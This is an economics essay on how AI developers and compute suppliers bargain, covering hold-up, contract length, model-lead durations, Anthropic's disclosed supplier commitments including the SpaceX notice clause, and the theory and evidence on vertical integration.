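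Simsek and Yildiz (2014) call this an election effect in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, because political parties may postpone a compromise when each expects to win the next election. Between 1947 and 1990, the US Congress enacted on average 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after it, according to a count they cite by the political scientist David Mayhew. But politicians may slow down before an election for other reasons, such as campaigning.

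A price war can remove the reason to wait. Suppose a successful release would leave only 40 to divide, all of it for the supplier. The supplier then expects 41 after the release and the leader expects 45. Together they expect 86, which is less than they could divide today, so both can do better by signing now. Optimism on both sides is therefore most likely to delay a deal when a rival would change the split without destroying much of the value.

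Optimism alone does not cause delay. In a 2003 paper, Yildiz proved that two optimists agree immediately if both will stay optimistic for long enough. Each knows that the other will keep demanding a lot, so neither can expect to gain much by waiting. Delay can occur if they expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz let the parties disagree about how often each will get to make an offer, and revise their beliefs as they watch who does. Each side expects the evidence to change the other's mind and thinks this is worth waiting for. They agree once new evidence changes beliefs too slowly to justify more waiting, on a date they could have calculated at the start.

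The parties may settle while they still disagree a good deal. Suppose they make one offer a month between them and discount at 10% a year. One expects to make 80% of the offers and the other expects to make 90%, and both hold these beliefs about as firmly as if they had already watched ten rounds. Yildiz's results imply that they will settle by the 19th month at the latest. Their estimates of their own shares will still add up to 124% in that month, and it would take more than 70 years of monthly evidence for the remaining disagreement to become too small to matter under any circumstances. The model concerns the right to make offers, but Yildiz notes that the same reasoning extends to beliefs about outside options and market conditions.

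A fixed date for a rival's arrival probably delays agreement more than a vague prospect does. Yildiz (2004) found in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* that optimistic bargainers who would wait for a firm deadline don't wait for a random one if offers are frequent. Simsek and Yildiz later showed that delay can still occur with an uncertain deadline if bargaining power changes slowly. They also found that optimists may wait for an event after which bargaining power will remain stable for a long time. The opening of a second advanced foundry might be such an event because it would affect every chip contract for years, whereas a new model that another will overtake within weeks is not.

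### How long each side wants the contract to be

A contract fixes terms for a period, so both firms have to consider how their bargaining positions will change during that period. Suppose a year's use of a cluster creates a surplus of 10, which the firms would split evenly today. Both also know that a rival developer will arrive in a year, after which the supplier could get 9 of the 10. If the annual payment gives the supplier 5, the leader would prefer a two-year contract and the supplier a one-year contract.

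The supplier and the developer can resolve this through the price. Getting about 6.9 in each year is as good for the supplier as getting 5 in the first year and 9 in the second. The length of the contract therefore matters less than it seems when both firms have the same forecast and pay little attention to risk.

If the supplier and the leader disagree about whether a rival will arrive, one contract length can be better than the other. If only the supplier expects the rival, it wants 9 for the second year and the leader will pay no more than 5, so they sign for one year. If only the leader expects the rival, both would accept any second-year payment between 5 and 9, so they sign for two years. A long contract may therefore be a sign that the leader thinks a rival is more likely to arrive than the supplier does.

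The preferences reverse if the supplier expects its position to get worse. If a price war would leave a surplus of only 4 a year, the supplier would like to lock in 5 for both years, and the leader would rather wait. The same is true if the supplier expects customers to gain a second source for its product. Memory makers and chip designers therefore have a reason to want long contracts during a shortage, even though each new developer is another customer for them.

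Long contracts can also delay a rival's arrival. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), point out that Nvidia and the large cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and that new entrants can't obtain similar ones in a reasonable time. A leader that reserves enough scarce capacity may keep another developer from catching up. A supplier that would gain from a second strong customer has a reason to resist such a contract, or to charge the leader extra for the delay it causes.

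By contrast, the 90-day notice period in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which starts in early 2027, lets either firm reopen the terms soon after the market changes. SpaceX also owns xAI, another AI developer. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that xAI could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. If xAI's models improved, SpaceX itself could become the rival developer, and the notice period would let it take the capacity back.

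### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, for about a year from March 2023. No model has led for as long since, according to the research group Epoch AI, which compiles the index. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

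Suppliers sign contracts with developers, though, and a developer often replaces its own leading model. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI led from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 until November 18, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead for about three weeks. OpenAI then held the record for six months with four successive models, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A model's seven-week lead can therefore be part of a six-month lead for its developer.

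The lead may not have changed hands in June. Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in that list but 0.3 points behind in another version of the scores, and the margin of error was several points. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, according to Epoch AI, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The record had risen by about 1.2 points a month over the previous year's releases, so a two-point gap represents less than two months of progress.

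Other rankings show similarly small gaps. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 in the September version of its index. The best model from Meta, the next developer, scored 48. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models by how often users prefer their answers. In March, the ratings of the top four developers were so close that a user would prefer the first developer's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

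If a rival developer is two months behind and takes about that long to catch up, the supplier gets almost its maximum of 75 in the model of an uncertain arrival. If the top two developers are already level, the supplier can play one off against the other immediately. But a small gap on a test does not mean customers will switch. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, even though it was struggling against OpenAI. A rival's arrival seems more likely to slow the leader's growth than to end its profits abruptly, so a supplier that bargains as if the leader were about to lose everything may ask for too much.

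It is also hard to predict which developer will arrive. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model, and judged that Google couldn't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. By early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers and Google seventh. In late October, it named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new number one. A supplier and a leader could easily have held very different forecasts in good faith.

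In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Neither figure measures how far the second-best closed developer is behind the leader.

Open-weight models affect the bargain mainly by limiting what the leader can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. They expect competition among developers to persist and most of the surplus to go to suppliers and to the firms that use AI. But a large price difference can also mean that customers don't regard the cheaper model as a substitute. Open-weight models also create some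 new demand for chips because many companies can run them, so they could raise or lower a supplier's breakdown payoff.

### A lead that a late rival cannot close

All these calculations assume that a rival developer will eventually catch up. But a lead might compound if the best model speeds up the research that produces the next one. The first developer to reach that stage could pull away, and a rival that arrived late would never become an alternative customer of equal value. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to improve AI its core business plan. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

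Once such a lead is secure, λ is zero, and two equally patient firms split the surplus evenly again. The surplus may be far larger than before, and the leader still needs chips to run its models, so an essential supplier's half could be enormous. Other developers would then affect the price only through whatever low bids they could still make.

When only one developer can win the race, the supplier can be in a stronger position before the lead is secure than afterwards. Suppose the leader needs one more cluster to pull away, and without it a rival developer will pull away first, after one year on average. The supplier would then get 50 from the rival and the leader would get nothing, so the supplier can ask the leader for 72.7 now. If the leader might also pull away without the cluster, again after one year on average, the supplier gets only about 62, because it too risks missing its best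 moment to sell.

A leader in this position would want to sign a long contract at a fixed price before it pulls away from its rivals. The supplier would prefer a short contract, or a payment that grows with the leader's profits, such as shares in the company. The leader might also use its models to design a replacement for the supplier's input. In that case, the split after the race would depend on when a second source of the input arrives, rather than on when a rival developer does.

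Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Second Thoughts argued that AI was starting to accelerate its own development in 2026, and that Anthropic's engineers had an advantage because they could use Claude Mythos, a model then available to outsiders only for cybersecurity. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that developers can keep much of the value they create, but treat self-improvement as a possible exception. The return of Google and the rise of Meta suggest that no developer had pulled away by autumn, though public rankings leave out models that a developer keeps for its own research. A leader that had started to pull away would know it before its suppliers did, and have good reason to sign its long contracts before telling them.

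## Investments made before the terms are settled

In the bargains described so far, the firms agreed on a price before spending any money. In practice, suppliers often have to spend first. A data centre takes years to build, and a developer may need months to rewrite its software for a new chip. Contracts also leave gaps and expire, and the firms then bargain again over things they have already paid for.

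Suppose a cluster costs 50 to provide and is worth 150 to the leading developer. If the firms agree on the price before the supplier builds it, splitting the surplus evenly gives a price of 100, and each firm gains 50. If the supplier builds first and nobody else can use the cluster, it can't recover the 50, so the firms bargain over the whole 150 and settle at 75. The supplier then gains only 25, while the developer gains 75. If the cluster had cost 90, the supplier would lose 15 at that price, so it would not build, even though the deal would create a surplus of 60.

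### Hold-up, monopoly and rising costs

A specific investment is spending that is worth much less if the intended trading partner drops out. Economists call it hold-up when a firm uses its partner's specific investment, once made, to demand better terms. Oliver Williamson described the underlying problem in the early 1970s, which is that a buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before signing but only a few afterwards.

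Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, quantify the exposure using the example of a printing press that costs its owner $5,500 a day, of which $4,000 repays the investment and $1,500 covers operation. A publisher has agreed to pay exactly $5,500. A second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can cut the rent to just above $3,500 without losing the press, because the owner has no better option. The owner then loses nearly $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day.

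Hold-up does not require a monopoly. Even if many firms had competed to install the press, its owner would still be exposed to hold-up afterwards. Ordinary monopoly pricing does not depend on customers having invested anything, and TSMC would be practicing it if it charged every customer a high price before any of them started designing a chip. It would be hold-up if TSMC waited until a customer had designed a chip for its manufacturing process and then asked for more than the customer would have accepted at the start.

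A firm may also ask for a new price because its costs have changed. Suppose the cost of providing the cluster rises from 50 to 60 after the firms have agreed on a price of 100. If they had known about the increase when they negotiated, an even split would have given a price of 105. A supplier that asks for 105 is splitting the increase evenly with the developer, while one that asks for 125 is probably taking advantage of the developer's dependence on it.

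Outsiders will often find it hard to tell a hold-up from a real change in business conditions, because a firm that wants to hold up its partner can blame rising costs. In the printing example, the publisher might claim that the newspaper business is doing badly, and the owner might invent breakdowns to get a higher rent. Courts are slow to settle such disputes. Klein and colleagues mention Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, citing "commercial impossibility", and was still in litigation nearly three years later.

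### Why firms invest too little

A firm that expects hold-up will invest less. Suppose an investment of I creates a value of 20√I. Each further unit of spending adds 10/√I, which is more than it costs until I reaches 100. At that point the value is 200 and the net gain is 100.

Suppose the investor bears the whole cost but expects to keep only half the value. Its gain is 10√I − I, and each further unit of spending adds 5/√I to its half of the value. It stops investing when this equals 1, at an investment of 25. The value is then 100 and the net gain is 75, a quarter less than the maximum. The investor gets 25 of the 75, and its partner gets 50.

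Both would do better if the partner could bind itself to pay 135 for the full investment. The investor would then gain 35 and the partner 65. But if the partner can reopen the price after the investor has spent the money, the investor has no reason to rely on the promise.

An investor who keeps a share s of the value spends 100s², and the net gain is 100 × (1 − (1 − s)²).

| Share the investor keeps | Investment | Value created | Net gain |
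|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The first row could describe one of five essential parties that share the value equally. Having many indispensable suppliers can therefore reduce what the parties build as well as what each of them gets. A good alternative use for the asset has the opposite effect. If the investor could sell the same asset to someone else for 80% of its value, this outside option would guarantee it 80%, and it would invest 64, for a net gain of 96.

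Lost investment is only part of the cost. Klein and colleagues point out that firms also spend real resources protecting themselves, for example by keeping standby facilities or larger inventories that they would not otherwise need. Some of what Anthropic spent to run its models on four kinds of chips may have been for this kind of protection.

### When both sides have invested

A developer can also make investments that are specific to one supplier. Suppose 40 of the developer's other costs are for software that runs only on this supplier's chips. If the developer writes the software before the firms agree on a price, and the supplier has not built anything yet, they bargain over 140, which is the 190 the developer can now earn less the 50 the cluster will cost. The price is then 120, and the developer gains only 30 after paying for the software.

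If both have already spent their money, they bargain over 190 and settle on a price of 95. The supplier gains 45 and the developer 55, close to the even split they would have agreed on at the start. The final division can therefore look fair when both sides are exposed.

An even split does not remove the reason to invest too little, because each firm still pays the whole cost of any improvement and keeps only half the benefit. If the supplier and the developer each have an investment of the kind in the table, an even split produces a total net gain of 150 out of a possible 200. Giving the supplier 75% would lead it to invest more and the developer to invest less, and the total would fall to 137.5.

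How specific the suppliers' investments are to one developer depends on the state of the market. The 2026 shortage protects suppliers for now, but they are likely to need new tenants in a slump, when other developers are also cutting back.

### What contracts can protect

The obvious remedy is to sign a long-term contract before anyone invests. A fixed price works well for investments that lower the supplier's costs, because the supplier keeps the entire saving. But it doesn't reward the supplier for making the cluster faster or more reliable unless the contract also prices those improvements. Klein and colleagues doubt that firms can cheaply write down every contingency. Even a clear contract may not be enough if a delay would badly hurt one side. The owner of the printing press could threaten to remove it illegally, and the publisher might give in because a newspaper cannot wait for a court.

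Many supply contracts require the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Such a clause takes away the developer's main threat, which is to leave, because the developer would still owe the money. The supplier can also show the commitment to its lenders. But the clause moves the risk of weak demand to the developer, and the supplier has less reason to please a customer that has to pay anyway. The supplier still depends on the developer's ability to pay.

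Prepayment protects the supplier more directly, and TSMC has asked some customers for it, but on its own it can shift the risk to the developer. If the developer pays the 50 for the cluster in advance and the firms bargain over the rest later, they again split 150 evenly. The developer pays another 75, so it ends up with 25 and the supplier with 75. If the developer advances only 25, each has 25 at risk and each ends up with 50. Paying in stages as the work progresses has a similar effect, because neither firm ever has much more at risk than the other.

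A developer can also pay to reserve capacity without promising to use all of it. This keeps other buyers from taking its place in the queue, but a reservation is worth little if the factory opens late. Reserving one input early can also make the developer more dependent on the suppliers of another. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic secures data-centre space early and delays committing to buy or lease chips until it knows better what it needs, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. The delay lets it choose between chips, but chip suppliers can bargain knowing that it has a building to fill.

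An exit clause keeps a firm from being stuck in a bad deal, but it gives up the protection of a long contract because either firm can threaten to leave in order to reopen the price. In a shortage, a ninety-day notice period favours the data centre's owner, who can find another tenant in that time, while the developer cannot build another data centre.

Reputation can fill some of the gaps. Klein and colleagues describe an implicit contract that firms enforce by taking their future business elsewhere, and cite evidence that business relations rely mostly on informal understandings that no court would enforce. Suppose a supplier could take an extra 25 today but would lose future profits of 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost profits are worth 50, so the supplier does better to forgo the 25. At 30% they are worth about 17, so it does better to take it.

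This remedy is probably weakest against the most essential suppliers, such as TSMC, because a customer that resents its treatment cannot easily take its next order elsewhere. A developer that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals, or to go bankrupt, also has less reason to care what suppliers will think of it later.

The remaining remedy is for one firm to own both sides of the deal. The standard example is General Motors and the car-body maker Fisher Body. Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) revisited their relationship ten years after the first paper.

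### Evidence from coal contracts

Coal is useful for studying the effects of specific investments because some power stations can burn a particular mine's coal much more cheaply than any other coal. A station beside the mine saves on transport, and engineers may have designed its boiler for that coal. The mine may also have few other customers nearby.

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. Joskow concluded that the data strongly supported the theory that parties make longer commitments at signing when investments specific to their relationship matter more.

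Firms in this sample behaved as if they feared hold-up, but the length of their contracts cannot show how often hold-up happens. Causation might also run the other way, if a utility chose to build beside a mine because it already expected a long contract.

Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this second problem by studying the US Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. The law made some utilities' investments less specific, for reasons unrelated to their existing contracts. Kacker compared how contracts changed for utilities that the law affected differently, and found wide support for the theory. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of contracts at one time.

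*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) studied 89 contracts from a single region, signed between 1972 and 1984. Mines that had invested more in reserves signed longer contracts, as did utilities with generating units built for a particular coal, though not every result fit the theory. Contracts were shorter between firms that had dealt with each other before, which suggests that experience with a partner can replace some of the protection of a long contract.

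### What Anthropic has promised to pay

AI supply contracts involve much more money, and most are secret. Anthropic disclosed some of its terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026. It left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so outsiders had to add up the individual deals. Kahn counted up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion, as did *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An amendment on November 2 gave a total of about $895.4 billion for compute and infrastructure.

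The terms of the largest contracts differ a good deal. The table combines details from Sean, Zinner and Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the commitment can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
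| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Lambda (part) | $34.9 billion | Not stated | Ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility |

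If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. The lengths of the contracts roughly fit the pattern in coal, though there are too few contracts to test the theory. Google and Amazon supply chips of their own design, which makes Anthropic's software for them more specific to those suppliers, and both contracts run for more than seven years. SpaceX supplies Nvidia chips that many developers can use, and its agreements can end much sooner.

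About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is conditional or open to termination. In many of these deals, the supplier still needs financing, a site or a regulator's approval. Nscale, for example, has promised only to use its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about whether suppliers will deliver, rather than whether Anthropic will withdraw.

The 24% may understate the share of payments that might never come due. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount is due in the twelve months after September 30, while a full year of SpaceX's capacity would cost about $37 billion. Anthropic apparently does not count most of the SpaceX payments as conditional, perhaps because neither side can give notice yet.

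Anthropic can afford the next year's payments. It expected to pay $69.8 billion in those twelve months, and Sean reports that it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It then completed its stock offering on November 20, selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price the 1.127 billion shares were worth about $93.5 billion, but the registration statement also allowed existing shareholders to sell, so some of the money may have gone to them.

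Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, less than a sixth of what it expected to pay suppliers in the year from October. It has been offering companies lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of its risk to them.

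No single customer can hold up Anthropic the way the publisher could hold up the press owner, because Anthropic can use the same chips to serve other customers. The danger is that many customers leave at once, for instance when a rival developer releases a better model. Anthropic's revenue would then fall, but its contracts with suppliers would not shrink to match.

### Checking the SpaceX exit clause

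SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), states that its computing agreements with Anthropic "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." Press reports in May 2026 nevertheless gave the impression of a large, long deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) multiplied a fee of $1.25 billion a month over three years, though it also mentioned the notice period.

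According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX added in the final version of its prospectus in June that this right began only after the first three months. Each firm had therefore committed to about six months, or at most roughly $7.5 billion, rather than the nearly $45 billion in the headlines.

The exit right still exists, according to Anthropic's October filing, but the firms have postponed it. The earliest exits are now in April and at the end of May 2027. The monthly payments will be about two and a half times the original fee once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The increase does not show that SpaceX used its position to raise the price, because the firms signed further agreements between May and October.

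SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the short term was SpaceX's idea, since it "might need the compute back at some point". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes posts in which he added that the firms might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the agreements.

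The size of the payments suggests more dependence than SpaceX admitted. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that even the original fee came to about $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, a single unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg later reported that it was Anthropic.

### Who could hold up whom

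From early 2027, Anthropic and SpaceX can each threaten to end their agreements. Suppose a month of the capacity is worth 5 to Anthropic and the contract price is 3. If SpaceX could rent the chips to others for 4, it could threaten to leave and get 4 from Anthropic. If Anthropic could use new capacity elsewhere for a net benefit of 3 after paying for it, it would pay SpaceX no more than 2. The exit clause therefore favours whichever firm has the better alternative at the time, and a continuing shortage would favour SpaceX.

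Anthropic has a reason to give up its short-term compute. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of it, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of this expense. (Earlier press reports had put the third-quarter margin at 11%.) Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute as capacity under its longer contracts becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to give up SpaceX's capacity first. But Anthropic can only threaten to leave convincingly if the replacement arrives on time.

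Google, Amazon and Microsoft have less to fear if Anthropic threatens to leave, since it would still owe them their minimum payments. They could put pressure on Anthropic by delivering late or by giving their own AI products priority. Anthropic can refuse to pay for capacity that Microsoft never delivers, but it would still lack the chips. If a developer loses three months of a six-month lead, cancelling the contract does not recover that time. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. That seems to be an ordinary delay, but it could hurt a developer as much as a deliberate one.

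Most of Anthropic's compute goes into research and development. Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third of it in the first half of 2026. If a supplier withheld some capacity, Anthropic could cut research first and keep most of its revenue while the firms negotiated. It would then need cash less urgently, though it might lose its lead over other developers.

The large suppliers have also invested in Anthropic, which gives them something to lose. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon's agreement caps its ownership at 12%, and Google's cap is 14.99%, unless they waive these limits. The shares are only a weak deterrent to hold-up. If Amazon owned the full 12% and extracted an extra $10 from Anthropic, it would lose about $1.20 as a shareholder and still be $8.80 better off.

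Broadcom is more exposed because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest is added to the debt and that the rate rises to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". The more rent Anthropic pays in notes, the more Broadcom stands to lose if Anthropic fails. If Anthropic ran into trouble, it could ask for easier terms, and Broadcom might agree because it would recover even less if Anthropic went bankrupt.

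A slump would give Anthropic similar leverage over the cloud companies. They could insist on their minimum payments, but they would have trouble finding other tenants if Anthropic failed. Anthropic might then win lower prices by saying it could not pay, whether or not this was true. As a listed company it has to publish its accounts, so its suppliers could check such a claim better than they could have in 2025.

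Some suppliers have yet to raise the money for their data centres. Anthropic warned that if their financing became unavailable or more expensive, its capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A supplier whose lender raises the interest rate has a real cost to pass on. But if Anthropic has already planned its next model around that data centre, the supplier could ask for more than the extra cost, and Anthropic might still have to pay.

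## Owning the supplier instead of bargaining with it

A developer that owned its supplier would no longer have to negotiate a price for that input, but it would first have to negotiate the purchase. An essential supplier that expects to get 50 of a surplus of 100 won't sell itself for less than 50, so buying it doesn't by itself make the developer richer. The developer gains if common ownership makes the surplus larger, or if it buys before the supplier's owners realise how much the developer's lead will be worth.

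With several essential suppliers, buying one can even lose money. A developer with four of them keeps 20 by the Shapley value. If it buys one, four parties remain and the merged firm gets 25, although the two firms used to get 40 between them. The other three suppliers gain the missing 15. Developing a replacement for the supplier's input works out better. The developer again ends up with 25, but it has no supplier's owners to pay off, so it gains 5 less the cost of the replacement. (Both results assume that the surplus stays at 100.)

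### What ownership changes

Klein, Crawford and Alchian presented common ownership as a cure for hold-up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why, in that case, firms don't keep merging. A company that bought its supplier could leave the former owner in charge, keep the old price and pay the former owner all the subsidiary's profit, and it would seem to do at least as well as before.

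Grossman and Hart start from the gaps in contracts. Suppose a publisher and a printer agree on a number of copies, the book sells well, and the publisher wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a second printing, the owner of the press decides. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, and they define owning an asset as holding all such rights over it. A company that buys its supplier can't promise to use these rights only when that is helpful, because nobody can list in advance the situations a contract leaves out. The former owner therefore expects interference and has less reason to put effort into the business.

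*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to keep other people from using an asset. In its example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only on one particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, and an equal share of 80 doesn't cover the cost of learning. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef gets half, or 120, and learns to cook. The skipper is easy to replace as a sailor, so has bargaining power only as the yacht's owner. A financing company that owns a developer's chips could be in the skipper's position once the lease runs out.

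The general argument takes only a few lines in Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*. Two managers each invest an amount x and bargain afterwards. An investment produces u(x) if they trade and v(x) if they don't, and v depends on which assets the investor owns. Each manager gets this fallback plus half of the gain from trade, and so keeps investing until

½ · u′(x) + ½ · v′(x) = 1

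Here u′ and v′ are the extra value from one more unit of investment, with and without the partner. The two managers together would gain the most if each invested until u′(x) = 1. But an investment is worth less without the partner, so v′ is smaller than u′ and both managers invest too little. Giving one manager ownership of an asset raises that manager's v′ and may lower the other's.

The underinvestment example from the previous section can show the size of the effect. Suppose a developer and a chip designer can each make an investment with a net gain of up to 100. Without the partner, an investment keeps 80% of its value if the investor owns both firms' assets, 40% if it owns only its own, and nothing if it owns none. The investor can then count on 90%, 70% or 50% of the value it creates.

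| Who owns the assets | Gain from developer's investment | Gain from designer's investment | Total | Total if the developer's investment matters three times as much | Total if the assets are useless apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm its own | 91 | 91 | 182 | 364 | 150 |
| Developer owns both | 99 | 75 | 174 | 372 | 174 |
| Designer owns both | 75 | 99 | 174 | 324 | 174 |

In the basic case, the firms do best to stay separate. The developer should own everything only if its investment matters more than twice as much as the designer's. If the two firms' assets are useless apart, it is better for either firm to own them all than for the firms to stay separate. Hart and Moore reach the same conclusion about a yacht whose galley and hull have different owners. A chip and a model built for each other would come close to this case.

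Moore warns that these predictions can change radically if the fallback the assets provide is an outside option, as David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998. Suppose the developer owns all the assets and its outside option is good enough to determine the split. The developer gets exactly what the option is worth, and the designer keeps every additional dollar it creates. Losing its assets could then make the designer invest more.

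### Double markups and foreclosure

Common ownership can also remove the double markup that arises when successive firms each set a price. If demand is again 100 − P and compute costs the supplier nothing, a separate supplier charges 50, the developer adds 25, and together they earn 1,875. A single owner of both would charge 50 and earn 2,500. But Lafontaine and Slade (2007) point out in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a survey of the evidence, that separate firms can often get the same result by contract. For example, the developer could pay a fixed fee and then buy each unit at cost, or the contract could fix the quantity, as large compute contracts usually do.

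The main danger is foreclosure, in which an integrated firm denies its competitors an input or charges them more for it. For example, a cloud company with its own AI models could rent a cluster to another developer, creating a surplus of 100 for the two to split equally. If the developer would use the cluster to take customers worth 30 from the cloud company, only 70 is left to divide. The cloud company would then want 30 for the lost customers plus 35 as its half of the remainder, so it would get 65 instead of 50. If it would lose more than 100, it would refuse to deal.

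Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. Refusing to rent them would protect Google's own products only if Anthropic couldn't get the capacity elsewhere. If Amazon or SpaceX supplied it instead, Google would still lose customers to Anthropic and would lose the rent as well. Competition among cloud companies therefore gives each of them less reason to refuse to supply a rival, though a severe shortage weakens this effect.

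### When firms integrate, and what follows

Kirk Monteverde and David Teece studied 133 car components at General Motors and Ford in 1982. The companies were more likely to make a part themselves if it took a lot of engineering effort to design or was specific to one company. Both effects were statistically significant. But engineering effort is an imperfect measure of specialised knowledge, because it also reflects how complicated a part is.

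Many later studies agree. Lafontaine and Slade list seven on specialised knowledge and training, and six found that such specialisation made integration significantly more likely. The exception concerned shoe manufacturers and their shops. Four studies of shipbuilding, shipping and trucking are more relevant to a developer with a short lead, because they examined inputs that are hard to replace at short notice. All four linked this difficulty to more integration, three of them significantly. The agreement is impressive, but Lafontaine and Slade suspect that journals may prefer studies that confirm the theory.

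These results support the general idea that firms integrate to avoid hold-up, but they don't settle whether a developer should buy a particular supplier. In the older theory, any increase in specific investment favours integration, while in the property-rights theory the effect depends on who makes the investment. If a chip designer's engineers contribute most of the value, that is a reason to leave the designer independent.

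Other studies examine what happens after firms integrate. Six of the ten studies of foreclosure in the survey found some, in industries such as cable television, petrol and cement. Most of these industries had already attracted the attention of competition authorities, so foreclosure is probably rarer elsewhere. Both studies that weighed the harm against the efficiency gains found the gains larger. None of the 16 studies of other consequences found that consumers were worse off overall. One of these, by Joe Kerkvliet, found that power stations beside coal mines all had some power to push down the price of coal, but those that owned their mine used it less.

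Lafontaine and Slade conclude that competition authorities should have to prove harm before they attack a vertical merger. That seems reasonable for an average merger but less convincing for a merger with a firm like TSMC, since few of the studies they review concern an input that almost every competitor in the world needs. Firms also choose whether to integrate, so those that did may differ from those that didn't in ways the studies could not measure.

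Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, dealt with both problems more directly. They studied American cable and satellite companies between 2000 and 2010, some of which owned regional sports channels. A company that owns the local team's channel has a reason to keep it from competitors. The study estimated what viewers watch and subscribe to and how companies set prices and bargain over channel fees, and then simulated mergers and break-ups. On average, integration benefited consumers when regulators required owners to offer their channels to competing distributors. The effects differed from channel to channel, and without such rules, some owners had reason to withhold theirs.

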